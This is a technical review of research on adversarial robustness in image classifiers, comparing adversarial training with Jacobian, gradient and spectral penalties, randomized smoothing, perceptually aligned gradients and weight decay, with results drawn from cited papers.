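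Jacobian penalties do not always help this much. Tsyganov and colleagues trained networks with several of them. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, accuracy under two-step PGD was 20.2% with no penalty, 20.0% with a spectral penalty, and 23.4% with their own penalty, which uses the norm with p = 2 and q = ∞. The most likely reason for the small gains is that the penalties were weak. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the spectral penalty did not reduce clean accuracy, whereas the penalty of Roth and colleagues lowered their 7-layer network's clean accuracy by nine points.

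### Why one gradient might not be enough

The same theory gives a reason to expect less from an input-gradient penalty. The input gradient comes from a single backward pass, which starts from a direction u that the loss sets as the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Roth and colleagues pointed out that this amounts to one step of the power method, which in general is not enough to find the most sensitive direction. In the example above, where J triples the first coordinate, suppose that the loss depends mostly on the second output, with u = (0.1, 0.995). One backward pass then gives a direction that J stretches by only 1.3, and a penalty along it would largely miss the direction that J stretches by 3. Roth and colleagues explained the failure of one-step adversarial training against iterative attacks in the same way.

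This argument assumes that the attacker wants to move the logits as far as possible, but an attacker really wants to change the label. Consider a classifier with two inputs and two classes whose Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}10 & 1\\ 10 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

Increasing the first input raises both logits equally, so it never changes the predicted class. Increasing the second raises one logit and lowers the other. The power method converges to the first input's direction, because J stretches it by 14.1 and the second by only 1.4. With two classes, the loss depends only on the difference between the logits, so its gradient points entirely along the second input. In this example, a single gradient gives the only harmful direction, while a spectral penalty mainly reduces harmless sensitivity.

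Johnson and Rim acknowledge the same limitation in their own method, whose directions depend on the network and the image but not on the label. With more than two classes, the direction in which the loss rises fastest can change during an attack, so extra steps may still help. Roth and colleagues did not include an input-gradient penalty in their comparison of training methods, and later input-gradient penalties have done much better than their argument suggests.

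### Bounds from above and below

Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, also treated adversarial training as a kind of penalty, but started from kernel methods. A kernel method maps each input x to a point Φ(x) in another space, which may have infinitely many dimensions, and uses a linear function there. The norm of that function, written ‖f‖ with a subscript H for the space, plays the role that the size of the weights plays in an ordinary linear classifier. In the space that Bietti and colleagues used, the mapping never increases the distance between two inputs, so

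$$|f(x)-f(x')|\;\le\;\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

A small norm therefore limits the effect of any Euclidean perturbation at any input. The space contains convolutional networks whose ReLUs are slightly smoothed and which have no constant terms. Nobody can compute the norm of such a network exactly, but it lies between two quantities that are easier to work with:

$$\sup_x \|\nabla f(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \|f\|_{\mathcal H} \;\le\; \omega\big(\|W_1\|,\dots,\|W_L\|\big)$$

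The function ω increases with the spectral norm of each layer, so a spectral penalty lowers an upper bound on the norm. A gradient penalty lowers a lower bound, and so does adversarial training, because its loss is never more than the clean loss plus ε times the norm. A small upper bound guarantees that the network is stable, but the bound can be so loose that lowering it restricts the network far more than necessary. A small lower bound does not guarantee stability, particularly since in practice it is evaluated only at training images, and the network's function may be steep elsewhere.

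Bietti and colleagues tested these methods on CIFAR-10 with VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network. They trained networks with each method at several strengths and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under 40-step PGD. Limiting spectral norms alone did not produce robust networks, which agrees with the results of Roth and colleagues. At low strengths, penalizing the gradient of the loss worked better because it kept clean accuracy higher while improving robustness to small perturbations. At higher strengths, adversarial training worked better, which Bietti and colleagues attributed to the failure of the gradient approximation. Adding a limit on spectral norms to adversarial training made the network even more robust.

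They also found that stronger adversarial training raised the product of the layers' spectral norms but reduced how much a perturbation near the training images could change the output. A possible reason is that the network has to separate whole balls around the training images, which can require a more complex function than separating the images alone. The increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial training resembles a global spectral penalty, which would push the product down.

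The results of Bietti and colleagues also count against a complete match between adversarial training and penalties at the data. When they penalized the gradient or the largest change in output, the upper and lower bounds stayed closer together than under adversarial training. Two networks can therefore be similarly stable near the training images but differ in how steep they may be elsewhere.

The methods differed on small training sets too. With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and standard data augmentation, VGG-11 reached a clean accuracy of 55.19% with a penalty on the loss gradient. It reached 51.25% with adversarial training and 51.32% with weight decay, with each method at its best settings. Bietti and colleagues suggest that gradient penalties may be easier to optimize because they need no inner search.

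Another difference may come from whether the adversarial term is inside the classification loss or separate from it. On 51 protein-classification tasks with 100 training sequences each, a separate penalty on the largest change in output scored 0.577, where 1 is perfect, while adversarial training scored 0.488. Both use PGD to find their perturbations. But a term inside the classification loss fades once the network classifies an example by a comfortable margin, which may happen early in these small tasks. The comparison does not isolate this effect, because the separate penalty also differs in acting only on the worst example in each batch.

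### How far the equivalence extends

Conference reviewers of Roth and colleagues' paper questioned whether its theorem applies to real training. One doubted that all perturbations of 8/255 would stay within a single region, but was satisfied after a closer look at the linearity measurements. Another objected that the condition would have to hold throughout training, and that the standard classification loss is cross-entropy, not a norm of the logits.

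The measurements of linearity only partly answer the second reviewer, because they were taken after training. Adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty both make a network more linear, so the network may well be less linear early in training, when the two methods could push it towards different features. Roth and colleagues considered it difficult to extend the proof to perturbations that cross into other regions, because the effect of each crossing depends on the particular weights and active units.

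The experiments also did not meet two of the theorem's conditions, because they used cross-entropy for adversarial training and PGD steps of limited size. The step size probably matters little, since larger steps made the networks more robust only up to a certain size, after which they made no significant difference. The choice of loss could matter more, because cross-entropy depends on the label and the spectral norm does not. The penalty still matched adversarial training, which suggests that the two are close in practice under wider conditions than the theorem covers. But this result comes from experiments on small images, and the theorem does not guarantee it elsewhere.

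The successful penalty may also not be much of an alternative to adversarial training. It takes as much computation as PGD training because it needs as many forward and backward passes. Roth and colleagues also describe a slightly more numerically stable version, which moves the image a distance ε in the most sensitive direction and penalizes the squared change in the logits. They appear to have used this version in the main comparison, since the settings they list for the penalty include a perturbation size of 1.75, the same as for adversarial training, and the original version has no such setting. If so, the penalty that matched adversarial training also involved training the network on perturbed images.

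The inner search is not always necessary, however. Johnson and Rim's penalty matched adversarial training for small perturbations of handwritten digits without an inner search or input gradients. It takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps.

None of these results establishes that the features are the same. Singular values measure how much a network stretches its most sensitive directions, but they do not identify those directions. Two image classifiers could have equal singular values while one responds to the outline of a dog and the other to a pattern that looks like noise. The alignment between attacks and sensitive directions does not show that the features are the same either, because Roth and colleagues found it in standard networks too. A more direct test would be to plot the most sensitive directions of both networks as images and compare them.

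## The view that robustness reached by any method changes input gradients

The MIT group had conjectured that image-like gradients might be a general property of robust classifiers. If so, a network that became robust without adversarial training should have them too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over random noise.

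### Robustness from random noise

A smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and averages the class probabilities that the network f gives them:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

If the top class has an average probability of p₁ and the runner-up p₂, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) can change the prediction, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1, this length is 0.53. Gradient masking can't explain the robustness, because the bound is proven rather than estimated from attacks.

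Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with added noise and no adversarial examples. They changed the pixels of a photograph, up to a Euclidean distance of 40, to raise its score for another class. With an ordinary network, the result was a grainy version of the original. With the smoothed network, visible features of the target class appeared, as they do with adversarially trained networks. At a noise level of σ = 0.25, these features were scattered over the picture, while at σ = 1 they tended to form a single coherent object. Adding adversarial training to the smoothed network made little difference to the pictures. Kaur and colleagues judged all of these results by eye.

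Part of the effect may come from averaging, because Kaur and colleagues averaged each gradient over 20 noisy copies, which makes gradients look cleaner in ordinary networks too. Using one copy gave only slightly less developed pictures, but much of the noise would still have averaged out over the procedure's 300 steps. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of averaging from that of training on noise, but it does show that image-like gradients don't require adversarial training.

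### Directions along and away from the images

A network's accuracy does not determine its gradients. As *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) notes, Srinivas and Fleuret showed in 2021 that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every logit changes every logit's gradient but not the predicted probabilities. Something about robust training must therefore favour image-like gradients.

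*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offered an explanation based on the geometry of images. Almost any random setting of the pixels looks like static, so natural images fill very little of pixel space. Srinivas and colleagues assumed that these images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Noise can move an image along this surface, towards slightly different natural images (on-manifold noise), or at right angles to it (off-manifold noise).

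They call a model off-manifold robust if off-manifold noise changes its output much less than unrestricted noise does. For a single output f, they measured this as a ratio:

$$\rho_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}$$

Here u is Gaussian noise and u_off is its off-manifold part. A second ratio, ρ₂, is the share of the input gradient's squared length that comes from its off-manifold part. Srinivas and colleagues proved that the two ratios become equal as the noise approaches zero.

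Suppose an image has two pixels, the manifold runs along the first, and the gradient is (3, 1). If noise with a small standard deviation σ is added to each pixel, the mean squared change in the output is 10σ², of which the second pixel contributes σ². So ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both 0.1. The theorem holds for any smooth model, robust or not, because both ratios measure the same thing. It does not explain why robust training would reduce sensitivity off the manifold more than along it.

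### The gradients of an ideal classifier

Srinivas and colleagues first considered what the gradients of a perfect classifier would look like. A Bayes-optimal classifier gives each class its true probability given the image, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \log p(y{=}i\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y{=}i)-\sum_j p(y{=}j\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y{=}j)$$

Each gradient on the right is a score, the direction in which the image becomes more typical of a class. Srinivas and colleagues assume these scores lie along the manifold, so any weighted sum of them does too. The sum also removes whatever does not help distinguish the classes. If cats and dogs appear against the same backgrounds, the background part of the score is the same for both classes. This part cancels because the probabilities add up to one, and only the part for the animal remains in the gradient.

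Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of an image the signal and the rest the distractor. They hypothesized that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they lie along the manifold of signals. To test whether robust networks ignore distractors, they put a letter A above or below each MNIST digit. A standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in an adversarially trained network. Signal and distractor are harder to separate for photographs in many classes, where the background often helps to predict the class.

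### Why an even penalty has an uneven effect

A penalty on the size of the gradient treats all directions alike. But the squared length of the gradient is the sum of an on-manifold and an off-manifold part, so the training objective splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{L(x,y)+\lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}}_x f(x)\|^2}_{\text{on-manifold}}+\underbrace{\lambda\|\nabla^{\text{off}}_x f(x)\|^2}_{\text{off-manifold}}\Big]$$

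The training images all lie on the manifold, so a network must change its output along the manifold to tell the classes apart. Reducing the on-manifold part of the penalty therefore conflicts with reducing the classification loss. Training can reduce the off-manifold part with little effect on the classification loss. In the two-pixel example, if the second pixel is always zero in the data, its weight affects the penalty but not the classification loss, so any penalty will push that weight towards zero.

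Without a penalty, nothing removes that weight. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves this for networks with one hidden layer, where only the weights into that layer are trained and the data lie in a linear subspace. The parts of the weights that point out of the subspace receive no gradient during training, so they keep their random starting values. If half the hidden units are active at an image and half the input dimensions lie outside the subspace, the off-manifold gradient very probably has a length of at least 0.35, however long training lasts.

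Weight decay multiplies these leftover weights by (1 − ηλ) at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the penalty strength. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, they shrink to 37% of their starting size after 10,000 steps and to less than 1% after 50,000. Smaller starting weights have the same effect. A parameter penalty is therefore enough to remove off-manifold sensitivity in this setting. *GrokAlign* (2025) also found that a network trained with weight decay became robust late in training, as its Jacobian at a training point became better aligned with that point.

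The argument is weaker if the off-manifold directions contain useful information. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 principal directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, so the data still vary a little in the others. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) counts such low-variance directions as off-manifold and argues that the best classifier must use them when the classes overlap in the remaining directions. For example, wing size separates most birds from most insects, but a hummingbird may have smaller wings than a large insect, so the classifier also needs a small feature such as a beak. The weak features that Tsipras and colleagues describe are also of this kind, and removing sensitivity to them reduces accuracy.

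There is some evidence from face classifiers that reducing off-manifold sensitivity lowers accuracy. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured the cosine of the angle between the input gradient and an estimated image manifold, which is 1 if the gradient lies entirely along the manifold. Two standard networks scored about 0.15 and 0.18, hardly more than a random direction would. Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned networks with a term that rewards alignment. In one network, the cosine rose from 0.175 to 0.406 and the gradients looked more meaningful, but accuracy fell from 96.5% to 91.8%. Accuracy was already down to 94.9% when the cosine reached 0.253. If off-manifold sensitivity were useless, reducing it should not have lowered accuracy. However, the term can also raise the cosine by making the network more sensitive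 along the manifold, and the estimate of the manifold may be poor.

### The same pattern with three training methods

Srinivas and colleagues tested their explanation by training ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a gradient-norm penalty, with randomized smoothing and with PGD in the Euclidean norm, each at many strengths. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and reconstructs it. At each image, this gave 128 on-manifold directions out of 3,072. They then added random noise of a fixed size along or away from the manifold and measured how much the output changed.

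To measure how image-like the gradients were, they compared them with the score from a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. For the comparison, they used LPIPS, which compares how a pretrained network responds to two pictures and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity.

All three methods gave the same pattern. Srinivas and colleagues divided it into three regimes:

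| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Input gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Falling, but still higher than on-manifold | Roughly constant | High | Mostly noise |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than on-manifold | Roughly constant | Still high | Most like the diffusion model's score |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Less like the score again |

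The decline in the excessive regime is consistent with the split of the penalty. Once little off-manifold sensitivity remains, a stronger penalty must reduce the sensitivity that the network needs to tell the classes apart. PGD training on small ImageNet images gave a similar peak at intermediate strength.

The curve for the gradient-norm penalty matters most for whether penalties can replace adversarial training. This penalty involves no search for an attack, yet it made the gradients image-like in much the same way as PGD training did. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that the two methods produced networks with nearly the same curvature on full-size ImageNet photographs. The peak complicates comparisons, because a weak penalty and a well-tuned adversarial method can produce very different gradients only because their strengths differ.

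Srinivas and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rigorously explain why robust training favours off-manifold robustness. Splitting the gradient into on-manifold and off-manifold parts gives a reason to reduce off-manifold sensitivity first, but it doesn't show that a deep network can change one part without affecting the other. They also had no access to the ideal classifier's gradient. The diffusion model's score is an imperfect substitute because it describes the whole image, including the background, which should cancel out of the ideal gradient. Finally, they measured sensitivity to random noise, which is easier to withstand than an attack.

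Similar curves also do not show that networks trained with a penalty and with PGD learn the same features. LPIPS compares each gradient with the diffusion model's score, not with the gradient of another network. The experiment did not examine hidden features, so the networks might still differ in how well they transfer to new tasks.

### From image-like gradients back to robustness

If robustness and image-like gradients go together, training for such gradients might make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this using only clean images. For each image and each class, they chose a target direction and penalized the angle between it and the gradient of that class's logit. Unlike an input-gradient penalty, this penalty does not depend on the gradient's length. Their best targets came from a diffusion model. They also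 tried simpler targets, pointing from the image towards a fixed picture of the class or the class average.

| Training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, Euclidean norm, ε = 0.5 | AutoAttack, maximum norm, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients aligned with one picture per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients aligned with the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
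| Gradients aligned with the diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean norm | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, maximum norm | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

On this network, alignment with the diffusion model gave most of the robustness of adversarial training, but with lower clean accuracy. It outperformed adversarial training on STL, a set of larger images with only 5,000 for training, scoring 65.96% against Euclidean attacks compared with 46.04%. Adversarial training needs a lot of data, so a small training set puts it at a disadvantage.

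It is less clear that the gain comes from gradients looking meaningful, because pointing every gradient towards one arbitrary picture of the class was enough to reach 46.63%. Any target that changes slowly from image to image may make the network smoother, whether or not it captures what the object looks like. But the diffusion model's targets added almost nine points, so their content probably matters as well.

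### Recent tests on reconstructed and generated images

Gradients that point towards recognizable images should make it easier to reconstruct what a network learned. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested this indirectly with face classifiers trained in 13 ways, including adversarial training and several privacy defences. They used an image generator to reconstruct the people in the training data. When they adapted the method to each network, its success closely tracked the network's robustness. They suggest that better-aligned gradients may be the reason, but they did not measure alignment. Their best fit also relied on scoring the reconstructions with an adversarially trained network, which may favour the features of other robust networks.

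A more demanding test is to start from random noise instead of a photograph. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, defined a network's perceptual manifold for a class as all the inputs that it assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. This is a property of the network, unlike the manifold of natural images. To sample from it, they started with random pixels and followed the gradient until the network was confident enough. They estimated its dimension from the variances λⱼ of the samples along their principal directions:

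$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

This measure equals the number of directions if the samples vary equally in all of them, and is smaller if a few directions dominate. On CIFAR-10, it was about 10 for the natural images in a class and about 3,060 for a standard network, out of 3,072 possible dimensions. Across 18 networks, it fell as robust accuracy rose, reaching about 250 for the most robust ones.

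Even for these networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that the main directions in which the samples varied aligned with those of real images only slightly better than chance. Samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy looked like noise for every class. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer, whose classes had dimensions between 80 and 140, but most of the other classes still gave noise.

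This limits what we can conclude from image-like gradients at a photograph. A robust network's gradients may follow the object closely near natural images, but far from them the network still accepts a huge variety of patterns that no person would recognize. The comparison is somewhat unfair to robust networks, however, because they are usually only 60–70% confident about real test images, so a 90% threshold selects inputs more extreme than any they would normally receive. The robust networks in the study also appear to come from variants of adversarial training, so it is unclear whether a penalty would shrink the perceptual manifold in the same way.

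## Whether weight decay can make a deep network robust

Weight decay is the simplest explicit penalty. It adds a multiple λ of the squared norm of the weights to the loss, takes almost no extra computation, and is already part of most training recipes. In a linear classifier, robustness depends only on the size of the weights relative to the margin, so weight decay has a good chance of helping. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, argued that it does help linear classifiers and that researchers had dismissed it too early for deep networks.

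### Telling threes from sevens

Galloway and colleagues revisited an experiment in which Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell handwritten threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of clean test images and 99% after FGSM changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Galloway and colleagues set the initial weights to the average three minus the average seven, then trained with weight decay. The error under attack fell to 59%, while the clean error rose from 1.6% to 4%. Gradient masking cannot explain the improvement, because FGSM is the strongest maximum-norm attack on a linear classifier.

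The special starting point is not essential, because strong weight decay leads to nearly the same weights from a random start. To see why, write the score as the length of the weight vector times the distance to the decision boundary:

$$w^\top x+b=\|w\|_2\,d(x)$$

Here d(x) is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. If the weights are large, the logistic loss is close to zero for every example well on the right side, so training depends mainly on the examples near the boundary. If the weights are small, the loss is almost a straight line over the whole data set, and every example counts about equally. The best direction is then the one that separates the classes most on average. It lies along the line joining the average three and the average seven, and both digits are visible in the resulting weights.

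This changes the features as well as the smoothness, since the input gradient of a linear classifier is a multiple of its weights. In the Gaussian example of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training in the Euclidean norm turned the gradient towards the same line. Weight decay and adversarial training therefore favour similar features for a linear classifier and a Euclidean attacker.

They differ more when the attacker is limited in the maximum norm, as here:

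| Training of the logistic regression | Clean error | Error under FGSM, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 99% |
| Weight decay, from the average digits | 4% | 59% |
| Weight decay, from a random start | about 4% | 64% |
| Penalty on the sum of absolute weights | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | about 4% | about 29% |

The last four classifiers have about the same clean error, so the comparison is fair. Of these, adversarial training did best. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights came closer to it than weight decay did, as expected against a maximum-norm attacker. A much stronger penalty of this kind reduced the error under attack to 25%.

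Galloway and colleagues still preferred weight decay. The adversarially trained classifier relied on a few pixels, and an attacker who set about 20 of them to white could defeat it. Penalizing the sum of absolute weights led to a similar solution with the same weakness. The classifier with weight decay was reasonably robust to both attacks, and its accuracy fell gradually as either attack grew stronger.

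They also disputed Goodfellow and colleagues' claim that the penalty in adversarial training fades once the model is confident. With a budget of ε = 0.25, the attack pushed so many examples to the wrong side of the boundary that the loss stayed in its steep, nearly linear region for most of training. In that region, subtracting ε‖w‖₁ from the margin has almost the same effect as adding it to the loss. Adversarial training therefore behaved more like an ordinary weight penalty than Goodfellow and colleagues had suggested, at least in a linear model with a large budget.

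### Small networks

Goodfellow and colleagues had also tried a weight penalty in a deeper network. Galloway and colleagues report that it penalized the sum of absolute weights in the first layer of a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. With a coefficient of only 0.0025, the network still got 5% of its training examples wrong. Galloway and colleagues objected that this was a single result from a network of unreported depth. Their objection is fair, and the result is also weak evidence about ordinary weight decay, which penalizes squared weights.

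Their own evidence came from CIFAR-10. They compared a four-layer convolutional network, trained with weight decay, with the adversarially trained WideResNet of Mądry and colleagues, which had about 250 times as many weights. The small network did better in three cases:

- When the attack swapped 26% of the pixel values at random, it was 63.1% accurate, compared with 31.7% for the WideResNet.
- When an attacker could set up to 1% of the pixel values to their maximum, attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time against the small network and 28.4% against the WideResNet.
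- Under PGD in the maximum norm, the small network was more accurate at budgets above 40/255.

These results don't show that weight decay can replace adversarial training, because the small network also trained on PGD examples for 200 of its 250 epochs. Compared with the same network trained without weight decay, it was usually three to six points more accurate at PGD budgets below 16/255. Above 16/255, the network without weight decay did better, but accuracy there was down to about 15%. The WideResNet was more accurate than the small network at the usual budget of 8/255, and the small network overtook it only at budgets where both misclassified most images.

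Weight decay did smooth the first layer's filters, the small patterns that a convolutional layer detects, which looked rough and textured without it. It also shrank some unneeded filters to zero. Galloway and colleagues suggest that PGD training on its own encourages rough filters, because it makes the classes harder to separate and the network then relies on directions in which the images vary little. This conflicts with the idea that adversarial training removes reliance on such directions, but the evidence is a picture of the filters in one very small network.

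*Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by some of the same researchers, contains a cleaner test of weight decay. The test used networks with two hidden layers, trained without adversarial examples on MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels. Some networks used batch normalization, which rescales each unit's input to have a fixed mean and variance over a batch of examples.

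| Batch normalization | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 98.19% | 53.2% |
| No | Yes | 97.62% | 87.9% |
| Yes | No | 98.22% | 8.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.23% | 66.2% |

Weight decay alone raised the accuracy under attack of the network without batch normalization by 35 points and lowered its clean accuracy by about half a point. However, the attack was mild. Its budget was 0.1 on images rescaled to unit variance, or about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 in the test on threes and sevens. The paper does not compare these networks with adversarially trained ones.

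In a linear classifier, weight decay also reproduced a known effect of adversarial training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues predicted that networks become more vulnerable as the number of input pixels grows, and found that PGD training largely removes this dependence. When Galloway and colleagues enlarged MNIST images from 28 to as many as 112 pixels across, the linear classifier's accuracy under attack stayed within about 4% of its value on the original images, given suitable weight decay.

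Batch normalization is one reason to expect less from weight decay in larger networks. If all the weights into a normalized unit double, the spread of their weighted sum also doubles, and normalization cancels the change. Weight decay can therefore shrink those weights without directly changing what the network computes. Most networks leave the last layer unnormalized, so weight decay can still shrink the logits, but it has less control over the output than in a network without normalization.

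At its usual strength, weight decay gives a deep image classifier no visible robustness to adversarial attacks. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, mostly with a weight decay of 0.0005. The network trained on clean images had a clean error of 10.45% and misclassified every test image under 40-step PGD at 8/255. Adversarial training raised the clean error to 26.34% but lowered the error under attack to 58.92%. These results don't show whether much stronger weight decay would have made the first network slightly more robust.

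### Why small weights do not keep the boundary away

In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying every weight by the same positive number only rescales the logits. With 20 layers, shrinking each weight by 10% reduces the logits to about 12% of their former size, but every decision stays the same and so does the distance from each image to the decision boundary. The size of the weights means something only relative to the size of the outputs. One can take account of this by asking for the smallest weights that still classify every training example with a margin of at least 1:

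$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i f_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\;\text{ for every example } i$$

Here θ contains all the parameters, f is the network's output, and the labels are ±1. For a linear classifier with no constant term, solving this problem gives the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that for a network with a single hidden layer, the resulting boundary can lie much closer to the training examples than necessary.

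Their simplest case has as many training examples as input dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, example i has the value 100 in coordinate i and zero everywhere else. Half the examples belong to each class. One robust network has a hidden unit for each example, with a weight of 0.02 on that example's coordinate and a constant term of −1. The unit outputs 1 for its own example and zero for all the others, and its output counts for or against the positive class according to the example's label. To change a decision, an attacker has to reduce the active unit's output to zero or make another unit's output positive. Either requires changing a coordinate by at least 50, so the network withstands any perturbation with a Euclidean length below 50.

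Halving the weights to 0.01 and removing the constant terms doesn't change how the network classifies the training set, because each unit still outputs 1 at its own example and zero at the others. But the other units are now at the threshold of becoming active. An attacker can raise the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the opposite class by 0.04 each, a perturbation with a length of only 2.83. Each of those units then outputs only 0.0004, but together they lower the network's output by 2, from 1 to −1, so the example is misclassified. The weak inputs in the example of Tsipras and colleagues cause a similar failure, because thousands of tiny changes add up there too.

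Weight decay penalizes the robust network more than the fragile one. The sum of squared parameters is 20,004 for the robust network and 10,001 for the fragile one. Using weights of 0.1 in both layers of the fragile network, instead of 0.01 and 1, reduces its sum to 200 without changing its outputs. Similar rescaling would barely reduce the robust network's sum. Much of this difference comes from the robust network's constant terms, which practitioners often exempt from weight decay. Exempting them here would reduce the robust network's sum to 400 at best, still twice that of the fragile network.

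The theorem covers every stationary point of the minimization problem, meaning every solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, even if it isn't the best one. It assumes that the m training examples are nearly orthogonal and have length √d, where d is the number of dimensions, and that each class makes up at least a fixed share of them. Under these conditions, a single perturbation changes the network's decision on every training example when it is added to the examples in one class and subtracted from those in the other. The perturbation points along the sum of the examples weighted by their labels, and its length is at most of order √(d/m).

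If m grows in proportion to d, the perturbation's length stays bounded, yet there is a network that withstands perturbations of order √d. With d = 10,000, the two lengths are of order 1 and order 100, ignoring constants. The same perturbation works on every two-layer network that satisfies the conditions, because it depends only on the training data.

The proof works the same way as the example. At a stationary point, each unit's weights are a weighted sum of training examples, and its constant term is never very negative. The units that push the output toward the wrong class are therefore at most slightly below their activation threshold. A short move along the perturbation brings them all to that threshold, and a further short move makes their combined effect large enough to change the decision.

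Vardi and colleagues mainly studied training without weight decay. For the logistic loss, earlier work had proved that once gradient descent with infinitely small steps classifies the training set well enough, it approaches the direction of a stationary point of this problem. Ordinary training thus already tends toward small weights, an effect called implicit bias. Weight decay strengthens this tendency, so there is little reason to expect it to make the network robust in this setting.

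However, the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer and only their training examples, which must be few relative to the dimension. In 10,000 dimensions, it allows up to 3,333 examples if they are exactly orthogonal, but only a handful if they point in random directions. The example with 10,000 units illustrates the mechanism but exceeds this limit. The theorem also doesn't cover training with a fixed amount of weight decay, which balances the size of the weights against the loss instead of requiring a margin of 1.

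The networks remained fragile even beyond some of these limits. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues trained on as many as d^1.5 random examples, far more than the theorem covers. One small perturbation still changed the decision on all the examples at or near the smallest margin, which made up at least 92% of the total. Widening the hidden layer from 100 units to 8,000 made almost no difference, so lack of capacity did not explain the fragility.

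Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the theorem to test examples and to training sets of any size. Their data form clusters with nearly orthogonal centres, and each cluster belongs to one class. They proved that the network has a small error on clean test data, yet a perturbation much shorter than √d changes its decisions. A network that withstands perturbations of order √d exists for the same data. A preference for small weights can therefore improve clean accuracy without improving robustness. This result also applies only to two-layer networks, and it requires the number of clusters to be small relative to the dimension.

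These theorems are compatible with the result of Melamed and colleagues that weight decay reduces sensitivity outside the subspace containing the data. The perturbation found by Vardi and colleagues is a weighted sum of training examples, so it lies within that subspace. In these simple models, then, the fragility that remains under weight decay lies in directions within the subspace.

### Weight size after adversarial training

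Xiao and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had larger weights than standard ones, which suggests that adversarial training does not work by keeping the weights small. For 88 VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they multiplied the Frobenius norms of the layers' weight matrices, where the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The product was consistently larger after adversarial training, and it remained larger when they divided it by the margin to account for the scale of the outputs.

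Stronger weight decay did not bring the weight norm under adversarial training down to the level of standard training. Across adversarial training runs with weight decay between 0.001 and 0.009, the smallest reported norm was 6.01 × 10¹², at 0.004, compared with 1.90 × 10¹² for standard training. At 0.006 and above, the network could no longer fit its attacked training examples well, and at 0.009 its error was 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

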